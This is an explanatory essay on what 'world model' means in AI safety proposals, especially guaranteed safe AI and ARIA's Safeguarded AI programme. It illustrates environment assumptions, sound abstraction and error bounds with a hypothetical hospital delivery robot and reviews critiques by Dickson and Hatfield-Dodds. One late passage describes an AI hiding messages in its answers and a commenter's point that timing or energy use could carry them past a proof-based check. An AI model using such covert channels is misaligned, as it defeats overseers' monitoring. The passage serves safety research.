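# The meanings of "world model" in AI alignment proposals, and what each asks a verifier to check

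## Where the phrase comes from and the terms it depends on

A world model is a stand-in for some part of the world that a person or machine can consult instead of the world itself. In current writing on artificial intelligence, the phrase usually means a trained system that predicts how its surroundings will change in response to actions. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford policy brief, defines it in roughly that way. Researchers in AI safety also use the phrase for the written assumptions behind a mathematical proof, for activity inside a neural network, and for a description that an outsider reconstructs from a system's behavior. A statement that is true of one of these can be false of another.

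### From Craik to machine learning

The idea is older than the field. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people predict events by running a model of them in the nervous system. In his account, a person translates an external event into symbols (words, numbers, patterns of nerve activity), infers other symbols from them, and translates the result back into an expectation or an act. This is how an engineer can find out that a bridge will bear a train before building it.

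Craik meant "model" literally. His definition covers any physical or chemical system with "a similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates", and one of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers. The machine adds up oscillations of different frequencies, and the sum follows the height of the tide at a given place, though the machine looks nothing like the sea. A model has to resemble the process only in the respects that matter at the moment, and Craik expected every working model to break down somewhere, by showing properties that the process lacks or by lacking properties that it has.

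Later writers mostly quote one sentence, in which Craik imagines an organism whose head contains a small-scale model "of external reality and of its own possible actions". The organism can then try out alternatives before committing to one. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* omits the words about actions, so the model covers only the organism's surroundings. Whether a world model includes the effects of actions is still one of the main differences between uses of the phrase.

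Early AI programs relied on models that people wrote by hand. SHRDLU, from the late 1960s, answered questions about toy blocks by consulting a miniature "block world". According to Quanta Magazine, such models did not work in more realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, saying that "the world is its own best model".

In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber paired two neural networks. In *Deep Learning* (2019), a retrospective on his own work, he calls them the controller C and the world model M. M learns to predict the consequences of C's actions. C uses M to look several steps ahead and picks the sequence of actions with the highest predicted total reward. In a variant that Schmidhuber named artificial curiosity, C was rewarded for M's prediction errors, which encouraged it to try actions whose consequences M could not yet predict.

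It is harder to say who introduced the phrase itself. Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, a paper for a 1990 conference, uses "model network" and never "world model". Richard Sutton's paper for the same conference, *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, uses "world model" throughout for a component "intended to mimic the one-step input-output behavior of the real world". It also cites work going back to 1981 that had added such a component to a learning agent. Sutton tested his agent in a maze of 6 by 9 squares. When it practised 100 imaginary moves in its learned model for each real one, it had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip, far sooner than an agent that learned from real moves alone.

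Schmidhuber's conference paper also said that a person could write down the equations of the environment instead of training a network to model it. This saves training time but requires outside knowledge. Two students, Josef Hochreiter and Klaus Bergner, tried it on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Before learning, the pole stayed up for about 25 time steps on average, and within a few hundred trials some attempts lasted more than 1,000. The best results came with the written equations, which Schmidhuber called a "perfect model". The model could be perfect because the cart and pole existed only as equations in a computer. He warned that a learned model's predictions might be wrong, and that a controller could get stuck repeating one action, so that the model never learns what the other actions would do.

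The phrase came back into wide use after *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) described training an agent inside its own world model.

### The basic terms, and a hospital robot

A hypothetical robot carries medicines from a hospital pharmacy to the wards. One corridor on its route is narrow, with side rooms opening onto it, and the hospital forbids the robot to enter while anyone is in the corridor.

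Most of the terms for discussing this robot come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* gives the standard definitions. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. For the robot, it includes the robot's own position and speed, the position of every person nearby, and whether each door is open. An observation is a partial description of the state, such as a camera image that does not show the nurse behind a closed door. An action is anything the agent can do at a given step, such as wait, go forward, or turn back. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. It may always give the same action in a given situation, or draw one at random with fixed probabilities.

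The transition function gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. Its usual symbol is P(s′ | s, a), where s is the present state, a the action and s′ the next state. Together with the policy, it fixes how likely any course of events is:

P(τ | π) = ρ₀(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here τ is the whole sequence of states and actions, ρ₀ gives the probability of each starting state, π is the policy, and ∏ₜ means that the terms after it are multiplied together over all time steps. OpenAI points out that the notation gives the policy the state as input, though in practice the agent has only an observation. The robot's manufacturer has π on a disk and can examine it, but nobody has P, which would have to include how fast nurses walk and when patients wander out of their rooms. Calculating the chance of an accident therefore requires a substitute for P.

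Two more terms, "safety specification" and "verifier", come from work on proving that AI systems are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. A safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier, in the widest sense, is the person or program that checks whether a safety claim holds. In this proposal, it is the component that supplies a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that other people can audit.

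The hospital's rule becomes a specification once someone writes it out formally. Let xₜ be 1 if the robot is in the corridor at time t and 0 otherwise, and let oₜ be 1 if anyone else is there. The rule then forbids any moment t at which xₜ = 0, xₜ₊₁ = 1 and oₜ₊₁ = 1. This makes explicit two decisions that were hidden in the plain wording. First, a patient who walks in when the robot is already inside does not cause a violation. Second, the corridor must be empty when the robot arrives, which is after it decides to go. The robot may correctly see that the corridor is empty, set off, and still break the rule because a nurse steps out of a side room a second later.

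This is why the rule needs some kind of world model. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that without one, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, such as whether the robot brakes whenever the camera image contains a person. The hospital cares about what happens in the corridor, so somebody has to specify how the robot's outputs affect it. In one of their examples, a household robot must do chores without harming anyone, and the world model has to cover the various layouts of homes and the constraints on the robot's behaviour.

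### Four questions to ask of any world model

Craik's organism has a model in its head of both its surroundings and its own actions, and the organism itself uses the model. Later uses of the phrase have separated these features, so it helps to ask where any given world model is located, what it describes, who uses it, and what counts as an error in it.

The model is easy to locate when engineers built it as a separate part. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) remark in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that in reinforcement learning with an explicit model, the designers determine where the model is and "there is no mystery involved". If a company trains a network only to steer the robot, nobody has built in a model, and researchers who suspect that one has formed must search the network for it. The premises of a safety proof can be stored outside the AI, in a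 file that the robot never reads. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the AI itself may remain uninterpretable, provided the verifier can establish what they need about its outputs.

Definitions of "world model" differ in what the model describes, and the main difference is whether it describes the present state of the world or the effects of actions. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto count as a model anything an agent can use to predict how the environment will respond to its actions. Li and colleagues say a network contains a world model if a simple function can recover a simplified state of the world from the network's internal activity, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network represents the robot's place on a floor plan. A model of that kind could represent that the delivery robot's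 corridor is empty now without containing anything about who will be there after the robot has moved. A network can also meet Sutton and Barto's definition without meeting the one Li and colleagues use. Li and colleagues note that, by their definition, the networks that Ha and Schmidhuber called world models do not necessarily contain one.

The user of a world model may be the agent, which consults the model to choose its next move, or a verifier, who uses the model to reason about an agent that has no access to it. The user may also be an engineer who trains or tests a machine inside a model that another company made. If a researcher finds a representation that the network itself does not use, the researcher is its only user.

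What counts as an error depends on that use. Schmidhuber cited Michael Jordan's observation that a controller can improve with the help of an imperfect model network. A safety proof can also rely on an imperfect model, but only if the model leaves out nothing relevant that can happen. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover all future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, to allow for more than can really happen. If the model of the corridor includes a door that the hospital bricked up years ago, a robot that plans with it will wait for people who cannot come. The proof still holds, because a robot that is safe with the extra door is safe without it. If the model instead omits a real door that someone uses once a year, its predictions would still be very accurate on average, but a proof that relied on it would not guarantee safety on the day someone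 used the door.

### Five answers for one robot

"The robot's world model" can accordingly mean five things.

- In provable safety it means the environment assumptions: a mathematical description of the corridor, its doors and, say, the fastest speed at which a person can walk, which serves as the premise of a proof.
- In reinforcement learning it means a learned predictor, a trained network that takes the current state and a possible action and returns what is likely to follow, so that the robot can compare going with waiting.
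- In interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, it means an internal state representation: activity in the robot's network from which a simple function can read whether the corridor is occupied.
- To someone who studies only the robot's conduct, it means the model implied by behaviour, a map of the corridor and its traffic that an observer could reconstruct from when the robot waits and which way it goes, an approach with roots in the good regulator theorem of 1970.
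- To someone assessing risks, it means a component that can fail or be attacked, such as a simulated hospital in which the manufacturer trained the robot and from which a side door is missing.

The risk assessor's world model will often be a learned predictor too, but the assessor is concerned with what depends on it. Zhang and colleagues warn that a flaw in a learned environment passes unnoticed to every system developers train inside it and every certification that relies on it.

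Suppose the manufacturer tells the hospital that its robot "has an accurate world model". Its engineers may have measured how well a network predicts the next few seconds of recorded video, or found that they can read the corridor's occupancy from the robot's internal activity 99 times in 100. The hospital's safety officer, who has to decide whether to let the robot out among patients, may think someone has checked the doors and walking speeds on which a guarantee would rest, but neither measurement establishes that. Readers of published safety claims that use the phrase may likewise mistake a claim established for one meaning for a claim about another.

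## The world model as the assumptions behind a safety proof

In a safety proof, the world model is the set of assumptions the proof starts from. Dalrymple and colleagues define it as "a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world". The proof cannot show that this description is true, just as a proof in geometry cannot show that its axioms are true. In a hospital, for example, the description might include the doors and people's walking speeds, and a safety officer would want to know whether anyone had checked them.

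### What the guarantee consists of

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches in which a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce a quantitative guarantee. The world model has to predict what would happen under different actions the AI could take. The specification can use only terms that the world model contains, so a rule about nurses needs a model that includes nurses. The verifier's proof certificate shows that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

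For the delivery robot, the claim fits on one line:

P_M(φ is violated | π) ≤ ε

Here M is the world model, φ the specification, π the robot's policy and ε the highest probability of failure the hospital will accept. Replacing M with a different model changes the claim, even though the robot stays the same.

The same robot with the same software may keep the corridor rule in a hospital where heavy side-room doors take two seconds to open, and break it in one where sliding doors open in a third of a second. It responds to any given camera image in the same way in both hospitals, so its inputs and outputs alone don't determine whether it keeps the rule. They are enough to determine some other properties. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives the example of adversarial robustness, which roughly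 means that tiny changes to an input do not change the output.

People easily confuse this world model with one inside the AI. Two of the paper's co-authors, Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, discussed the framework on *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host, Nathan Labenz, first linked it to the debate over whether today's AI systems have world models. Ammann replied that one should think of the framework's model as separate from the AI system. Nearly half an hour in, Labenz concluded that there were "maybe 2 world models operating here", one inside the black-box AI and one outside it.

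### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The examples on the right apply their scale to the robot.

| Level | What serves as the world model | The delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explicit model; the assumptions are implicit in the AI's training data and design | A network trained on corridor recordings, with nothing written down about corridors |
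| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that generates the next few seconds of corridor traffic |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature | A program that proposes many theories of how people move, including the ones experts already hold |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps built with AI help, that human experts have fully audited | A written model of doors, people and sensors that the hospital's engineers have read line by line |
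| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics | A proof from mechanics that a door cannot open in under a second |
| 5 | No model; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | A property that the robot keeps whatever the building and the people in it are like |

Level 0 has no world model, so it falls outside the definition of guaranteed safe AI, which requires an explicit one. Level 5 has no model either, because its guarantee is meant to be general enough not to need one. The corridor rule could reach Level 5 only if the robot stayed out of the corridor altogether, because in some possible world a nurse gets there in a tenth of a second.

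The scale mixes several of the meanings that "world model" has elsewhere. At level 0, any world model must be hidden in the AI's network or implied by its behaviour. The simulator at level 1 is a learned predictor, like those that reinforcement learning agents plan with. From level 3 upwards, the phrase clearly means assumptions about the environment that a person can read. Level 2 lies in between, and resembles co-author Yoshua Bengio's proposal to reason with a probability distribution over many theories. Two manufacturers could both truthfully say that they had verified their robots against a world model, even if one had used a neural network that nobody understands and the other a document that a door engineer had signed.

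The level also determines how a verifier can check the model. At level 1, a verifier can only compare the model's predictions with what happens. At level 3, an expert can read the model and point out that it omits the linen lift. At level 4, a computer can check the proof that connects the model to physics, but people still have to agree that the physical description fits this particular door. Dalrymple's programme aimed at levels 2 to 4, which excludes the black-box simulator.

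Ammann pointed out on the podcast that one model can combine levels. She thought level 4 might be feasible for hardware components, such as tamper-proof devices, and expected less rigour and more allowance for uncertainty in complex domains. In the hospital, an engineer might calculate the door's fastest opening time from its motor and mass. Physics sets only very loose limits on what a person will do, so the part of the model that covers people would have to rest on expert judgement.

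### Sound abstraction

A model that left nothing out would be as complicated as the hospital, so a useful model has to simplify. Formal verification does this with a sound abstraction, a simplified model that allows for everything the real system can do, so that a safety proof about the model also holds for the real system.

Write s → s′ if the real system can go from state s to state s′ in one step, and a ⇝ a′ if the model allows a step from a to a′. Let α be the function that turns each real state into its simplified counterpart. The central condition is that

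s → s′ implies α(s) ⇝ α(s′)

for every pair of real states. In addition, every real starting state must correspond to a starting state of the model, and α must never turn an unsafe state into a safe one.

A proof that the model never reaches an unsafe state then also shows that the real robot never breaks the rule. Suppose the robot could break it after some number of steps. Applying α to each state along the way gives a sequence of steps that the model allows, by the central condition. The model could then reach an unsafe state too, which contradicts the proof.

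For the corridor, α can discard the nurses' names, the colour of the walls and what is on the trolleys. It has to keep people's positions, or at least whether anyone is close enough to matter. The argument shows that a robot that is safe in the model is safe in the real system, but not the converse. A model that allows more than the real system does may contain accidents that could never happen, and the verifier will then reject a safe robot.

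An accurate model that omits a rarely used door fails the central condition, because the real corridor can change in a way that the model rules out. A model in which any door may open at any moment is sound, even though it predicts almost nothing about doors.

### People as a set of possibilities

"Any door may open at any moment" is an example of nondeterminism. The model lists what a person might do without giving probabilities, and the proof has to hold for every action on the list. Dalrymple calls this uncertainty Knightian, as distinct from Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, and he wanted a modelling language that could express both. When a model contains nondeterminism, the verifier searches for the worst case, in effect treating the nurse as an opponent who is trying to make the robot break the rule.

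It makes sense to model people with a set of possible movements because the set still covers their behavior when their habits change, as long as nobody does anything outside it. The hospital could instead count how often each door opened last month and turn the counts into probabilities, but these would go out of date when the ward changed its shifts. The robot itself might also change them, because staff who learn that it always stops for them may stop looking before they step out.

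A world model that allows for too many possibilities can make a system too cautious to be useful. On the podcast, Ammann described a model of chemical toxicity so conservative that it outputs only uncertainty about whether a substance is safe, so nobody may synthesise anything. A robot that delivers medicines would never leave the pharmacy if its model allowed people to appear anywhere instantly. Somebody has to choose which human behaviours the world model allows. The set must be large enough to include what people do and small enough for the robot to make its deliveries.

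### A proof for the corridor

Nondeterminism and probability can work together in a single proof. For the robot, a state now has to record not only where everyone is but also how far each side door is open and whether the sensors are working. Before each entry the robot checks the corridor. The hospital's engineers might write down these assumptions:

- Nobody moves faster than 3 metres per second.
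- A closed side door takes more than one second to open wide enough for a person to come through.
- The robot is inside the corridor one second after the check.
- The robot makes at most 400 checks in a shift.
- At any given check, the sensors are faulty with probability at most p. If they are not faulty, they report every person in the corridor or within 3 metres of either end, and every side door that is not shut.

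The policy is to enter only if the sensors report no people and no open doors. The specification allows at most 1 in 10,000 shifts with an entry into an occupied corridor:

max over h of P(at least one forbidden entry in a shift | π, h) ≤ 1/10,000

Here h stands for any way the people in the hospital might behave within the assumptions. Taking the maximum over h makes the guarantee hold for every such behavior.

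If the sensors work and report nothing at a check, nobody can be in the corridor a second later. The sensors would have reported anyone already there. Anyone beyond the ends was more than 3 metres away and could not cover that distance in a second, and anyone in a side room was behind a shut door that could not open in time. The robot can therefore break the rule only after a check with faulty sensors. With at most 400 checks in a shift, the probability of that happening is at most 400 × p, so the specification is met if p is no more than 1 in 4 million.

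The number of checks matters more than the number of deliveries, because every check is another chance to miss someone. A robot that makes 40 trips may check the corridor ten times on each one while it waits for people to leave. The bound holds even if faults are not independent, as when a smear on the lens spoils fifty checks in a row, provided the probability of a fault at each check is as low as the engineers assumed.

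The proof depends on every number in the list. If a software update delays the robot's arrival from one second to one and a half, the steps about the ends and the side doors both fail, even though the network that recognises people works as well as before. If a resuscitation team sprints round the corner at 6 metres per second, the theorem is still correct, but it does not apply to that corridor at that moment. Dalrymple planned for such cases by having software compare incoming data with the model while the system runs, and by training a more cautious backup policy to take over when the main one cannot be verified. Proving that the conclusion follows from assumptions like these does not show that they match a real building.

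### How much of the world the model has to contain

In the examples that Dalrymple and colleagues give, the size of the world model varies enormously. For a program, it may be no more than the conditions that the inputs have to satisfy, which a programmer can write in an afternoon. For an AI that designs chemicals, it may be a model of the human body, and nobody yet has such a model.

An online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues centred on this difference. A sceptic argued that the model would have to be about as intelligent as the AI it was meant to constrain. Being conservative would not help much, the sceptic said, because a model that could not distinguish safe code from code with an undiscovered security hole would have to forbid all code. A defender of the plan replied that the model need only predict the variables the specification mentions, over the range of outputs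 the AI may produce. Cryptographers prove protocols secure, under stated assumptions, without predicting the people who use them, and engineers can show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate.

The sceptic was not persuaded, arguing that the variables in a specification can depend on anything else in the world, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting everything. The sceptic added that existing tools already work for protocols and bridges, so the plan needs a case in which they fail and a new world model succeeds. The defender offered the human body as an example. With a detailed enough computational model of the body, one could prove whether a given chemical is harmful to swallow, even if the AI that designed the chemical knew many things the model did not cover. No such model exists, as the defender acknowledged, but AI tools might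 make one possible.

Both were right about some specifications. The corridor rule mentions only positions and times, and with a few physical limits, the world model can leave out everything else that happens in the hospital. For a rule that the robot's deliveries must never harm a patient, the model would also have to include prescriptions, allergies and the nurse who picks up the wrong bag. The size of the world model depends largely on how ambitious the specification is, and a manufacturer can make a proof much easier by quietly choosing the narrower rule.

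On the podcast, Ammann accepted that the framework is not suited to producing a provably safe chatbot that converses in ordinary language. Goldhaber would only say "not yet". He said the strategy starts in areas where people can build good models, such as physical infrastructure and software, and spreads from there like an oil spot.

### Making the world fit the model

Eight months before the framework appeared, Tegmark and Omohundro, who both later helped write it, made a more sweeping proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argued that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Powerful hardware would run only "proof-carrying code", software that can supply a proof that it meets its specification. "Provable contracts" would govern physical devices. Secure hardware would check that an action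 complies with a formal rule before a drone takes off or a DNA synthesiser starts up.

Much of their case depends on proofs being easier to check than to find. Finding a proof may require an enormous search, but a checker for the proof system Metamath takes only 300 lines of Python, so an untrusted AI can do the searching. No similar program can check a world model. The model is what Dalrymple calls the "root of trust" for the system's certification, so teams of people have to audit it, and it has to be in a language they can read.

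Tegmark and Omohundro ask for formal models of the hardware, of what an adversary can do, and of which outcomes are acceptable. All of these are environment assumptions. Their most original idea is to build the environment so that the assumptions are true. They write that the guarantees of hardware built this way are like laws of physics to a program, because the program can no more get around them than a person can build a perpetual motion machine. The hospital could do something similar on a small scale by fitting door closers that prevent a door from opening in less than a second.

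They also argue from logic. Gödel's completeness theorem says that a statement has a proof if it is true in all models, where a "model" is any structure that satisfies the axioms. They reason that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This is right for a completely described finite machine. If the description is incomplete, the theorem guarantees only that an unprovable property fails in some world the description permits, which may not be the actual world. For example, if the engineers forget to specify how fast doors open, they cannot prove the corridor rule, even if every door in the building opens slowly.

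The same caution applies to the paper's best-known argument, that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. The impossibility is proved for the formal model, which may differ from the physical system. Tegmark and Omohundro list this gap among their open problems. They write that any physical system can be approximated as a computation, and that a "key challenge" is to bound the errors in that approximation and work out how they affect the system's behaviour.

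### From power grids to firewalls

ARIA's programme set out to build such proofs for systems in the physical world. The first version of Dalrymple's thesis, from February 2024, described a "gatekeeper". Frontier AI would help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, search for proofs about it, and train a controller that was easy to verify. Possible applications included electricity grids, medical devices, epidemics and robots in human environments. One sample specification limited the probability that the AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. To evaluate that probability, a model must describe what happens both when the controller acts and when it does nothing.

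Dalrymple limited the difficulty by restricting applications to those that scientists already understood in principle, could measure in enough detail, and could predict without tiny initial differences overwhelming the result. Any remaining difficulty should come from the problem having many interacting parts.

In November 2025 the programme changed direction. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. He cancelled the competition for a team to develop specialised AI and put the effort into the tools for writing and checking models and proofs. The tools would also serve software, hardware and other areas, instead of "narrowly targeting" the control of physical systems. His leading candidate for a demonstration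 was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control that once ran over dedicated wires and now use the internet.

Ammann's May 2026 thesis for *Safeguarded AI*, written after she became programme director, confirms that applications will begin with cybersecurity and extend to physical systems as the tools mature. It also moves £18 million from training AI models to tools. Ammann cites a US military research programme in which verified software components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, one of them a helicopter with a crew. In the past, the effort of writing such proofs has grown too quickly with the size of the system, and she expects AI to change this.

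For the first applications, the move narrows what has to be modelled. An attacker on the internet can only send data to a firewall, so the model can allow any sequence of bits at any time. This covers every remote attacker, however clever, without a theory of what attackers want. There is no comparable list of what people in a corridor might do. Tegmark and Omohundro made the related point that it is quite easy to specify formally that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials.

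A narrower model also supports a narrower safety claim. A thief who uses a stolen password has valid credentials, so the login specification is satisfied. A verified firewall may pass on an authorised command that empties a reservoir. Proofs about software also still depend on some physical assumptions, such as that the processor carries out its instructions correctly. Ammann's list of future applications therefore includes processors and software verified against models of the hardware. If an attacker can touch the machine, the model must cover far more of the physical world. Tegmark and Omohundro want proof that a device would detect every physically possible form of tampering, and suggest sensors for temperature, radiation, acceleration, pressure, and electric and magnetic fields.

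The programme's long-term ambition has not shrunk. Ammann still wants a modelling language for continuous and random processes, neural networks, and both kinds of uncertainty, and she still lists "robotics in human environments". She expects that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to examine with particular care. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro had named generating verified code and proving it correct as the two really hard steps.

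If the hospital bought a robot with a verified firewall, it could have good grounds to believe that no outsider can send the robot commands over the network. To learn whether the robot will enter an occupied corridor, the safety officer would still need the model that includes the doors.

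## From a proof about the model to a claim about the world

A hospital that buys a verified delivery robot wants to know what will happen in its own corridor. The proof is about a model of the corridor, and getting from one to the other takes an argument with two premises:

- Proof premise: in everything the model allows to happen, the robot keeps the safety specification.
- Coverage premise: the model allows everything relevant that can happen in the real corridor.
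- Conclusion: the robot keeps the safety specification in the real corridor.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, but a proof checker establishes only the proof premise. It confirms that each line of the proof follows from earlier ones, and it checks nothing about the actual hospital.

The condition for a sound abstraction looks like a mathematical version of the coverage premise. A verifier can prove that the condition holds when the real system is fully described, as a program is. But nobody has a full description of the corridor. However detailed the engineers' calculations are, they depend on a statement about a physical object, such as the mass of a door on the ward, which a person has to support with evidence.

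Coverage is part of the definition of guaranteed safe AI, so a robot whose model leaves out the linen lift does not qualify, even if its proof is flawless. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that designers' assumptions "may hold only part of the time", so coverage is a matter of probability.

### How small errors add up

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of how to allow for doubts about the model. Suppose the specification covers n time steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. If the robot provably keeps the specification in the model, it will keep it in the real world with probability at least

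(1 − ε)ⁿ

An ε of one in a million sounds small. With one step per second, the bound falls like this:

| Running time | Steps (n) | (1 − ε)ⁿ | 1 − nε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-hour shift | 28,800 | 0.972 | 0.971 |
| 1 day | 86,400 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 1 week | 604,800 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 30 days | 2,592,000 | 0.07 | below zero, so no guarantee |

The last column is there because "per step" can mean two things. The probability of getting through n steps without an error is the product of each step's probability of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. Each factor is guaranteed to be at least 1 − ε, and the product at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, only if ε bounds the chance of an error at that step given that there has been none before. If ε bounds only the overall chance of an error at each step, the chances may add up, and the guarantee weakens to 1 − nε.

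Suppose an automatic fire-alarm test opens every side door for one second, at a random moment in each period of a million seconds (about eleven and a half days). The chance of a test in any given second, ε, is exactly one in a million. By the end of a period (n = 1,000,000), the test is certain to have happened. The chance that the doors stayed shut throughout is therefore zero, which 1 − nε gives correctly, but (1 − ε)ⁿ gives about 0.37. The second formula fails because the longer the doors have gone without a test in that period, the more likely one becomes in the next second.

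Both expressions are lower bounds on safety. The 0.07 means that the proof and the error rate together can guarantee no more than a 7% chance that the robot will follow the rule for a month. The actual chance may be higher, because many model errors do no harm. For example, somebody may sprint down the corridor while the robot is charging in the pharmacy.

The formula also overstates the risk from errors that are present from the start. For example, a builder may have fitted the wrong doors, making the model wrong from the first second. If the chance of that is one in a thousand, a single ε for all steps must be at least one in a thousand, and the bound drops below 0.03 within an hour, although this risk does not grow with time. Counting such errors once, with a separate probability δ, gives a better bound of (1 − δ)(1 − ε)ⁿ.

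The chance of a model error can easily exceed the failure probability in the proof. The corridor proof allowed one bad shift in 10,000. If ε is one in a million per second, the chance of a model error during an eight-hour shift may be as high as 2.8%, nearly 300 times the proof's limit.

The hospital would also need evidence for ε, which the proof takes as given. To show with 95% confidence, by observation alone, that model errors affect at most one shift in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 shifts without an error. At three shifts a day, that would take 27 years. A hundred robots could do it in 100 days, but the hospital would have to assume that the places they worked were alike in every way that mattered.

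Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a million miles of safe driving supports a low failure rate only if conditions stay the same, and that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them. The framework was meant to provide more assurance than testing can. It may do so where engineers can derive ε from something they understand better, such as the mechanics of a door. Elsewhere they have to estimate ε by testing, so the estimate has the same weaknesses as other test evidence.

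### Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds

Andrew Dickson argues that the coverage premise is out of reach for most of the dangers people worry about. Formal verification needs a complete set of rules, and nobody has one for biology, let alone for society. Even with the rules, a verifier would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions, such as the state of a patient's cells. Dickson uses the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, to show what verification achieves in practice. Its engineers verified the onboard software, but they did not prove anything about the physical process of landing, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer.

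Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that if a developer proves a system safe relative to a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". The developer still has to convince people that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer developers to spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or would not happen. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but objects to inflated claims for it.

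Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds are both right that a proof cannot establish its own coverage premise. Dickson's objection is more sweeping because it implies that nobody can build the required models for the most serious threats, while Hatfield-Dodds's applies even where somebody can build them.

### Which replies work

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) answers Dickson first with conservative models, which can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right even if no one knows what the temperature will be or has complete data on the starting conditions.

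Her most detailed example is a reply to Dickson's claim that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann argues that someone who only wants to rule out infection can ask the easier question of whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. To answer that, it would be enough to model how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the cell's surface, within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because a conservative model usually rules out some safe things along with the dangerous ones.

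This answers the demand for a whole simulated body well, but only partly answers the complaint about missing rules. The test needs a complete list of the proteins on human cells and a reliable theory of how they interact, and a genetic sequence might do harm without entering cells in this way. Hatfield-Dodds mentioned that biologists had recently found RNA in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles, for no known reason. A conservative model can allow for unknown values of the things it includes, but it gives no protection against something nobody thought to include unless it allows for practically anything, which would make it useless.

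To stop an AI from hiding messages in its answers, Ammann proposes requiring a proof that each answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give the answer or decline, so it conveys at most one bit of information. A commenter on Ammann's post pointed out that the AI might also send information through how long it took to answer or how much energy it used, and a proof about the content of the answers would not cover either.

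Hatfield-Dodds criticised the idea of DNA synthesis machines that verify that their products are safe for humans, saying this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied in a comment on the same post that he and Tegmark had not proposed this. He described a biosafety board that would list the permitted sequences and a "gatekeeper" that would ensure the machine made nothing else. This problem requires less biology, because the world model has to cover the machine and the ways of tampering with it but can leave out the human body.

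That answers the objection for a machine with a list, but advocates have also proposed more than this. In a 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro imagined AI systems that would release biochemical designs only if these were "provably safe for humans". The DNA example in Dalrymple and colleagues calls for a world model of "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology". Omohundro's version does move the problem, as Hatfield-Dodds complained, but it gives the biological question to a board of biologists, so the proof only has to answer a question about a machine.

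The most general reply is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any method. This is true if "ensure" means "prove", but hospitals have trusted human porters for generations because of long experience with them, without a formal model of a porter. The reply shows that the framework is not unusual in depending on assumptions, but it doesn't give a reason to believe any particular assumption.

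Explicit assumptions are a better answer to Hatfield-Dodds when they are easier to check than the original question. It is hard to tell whether a robot is safe, but easy to check with a stopwatch whether a door takes more than a second to open. If the assumptions had to include a theory of how patients respond to persuasion, writing them down would help very little.

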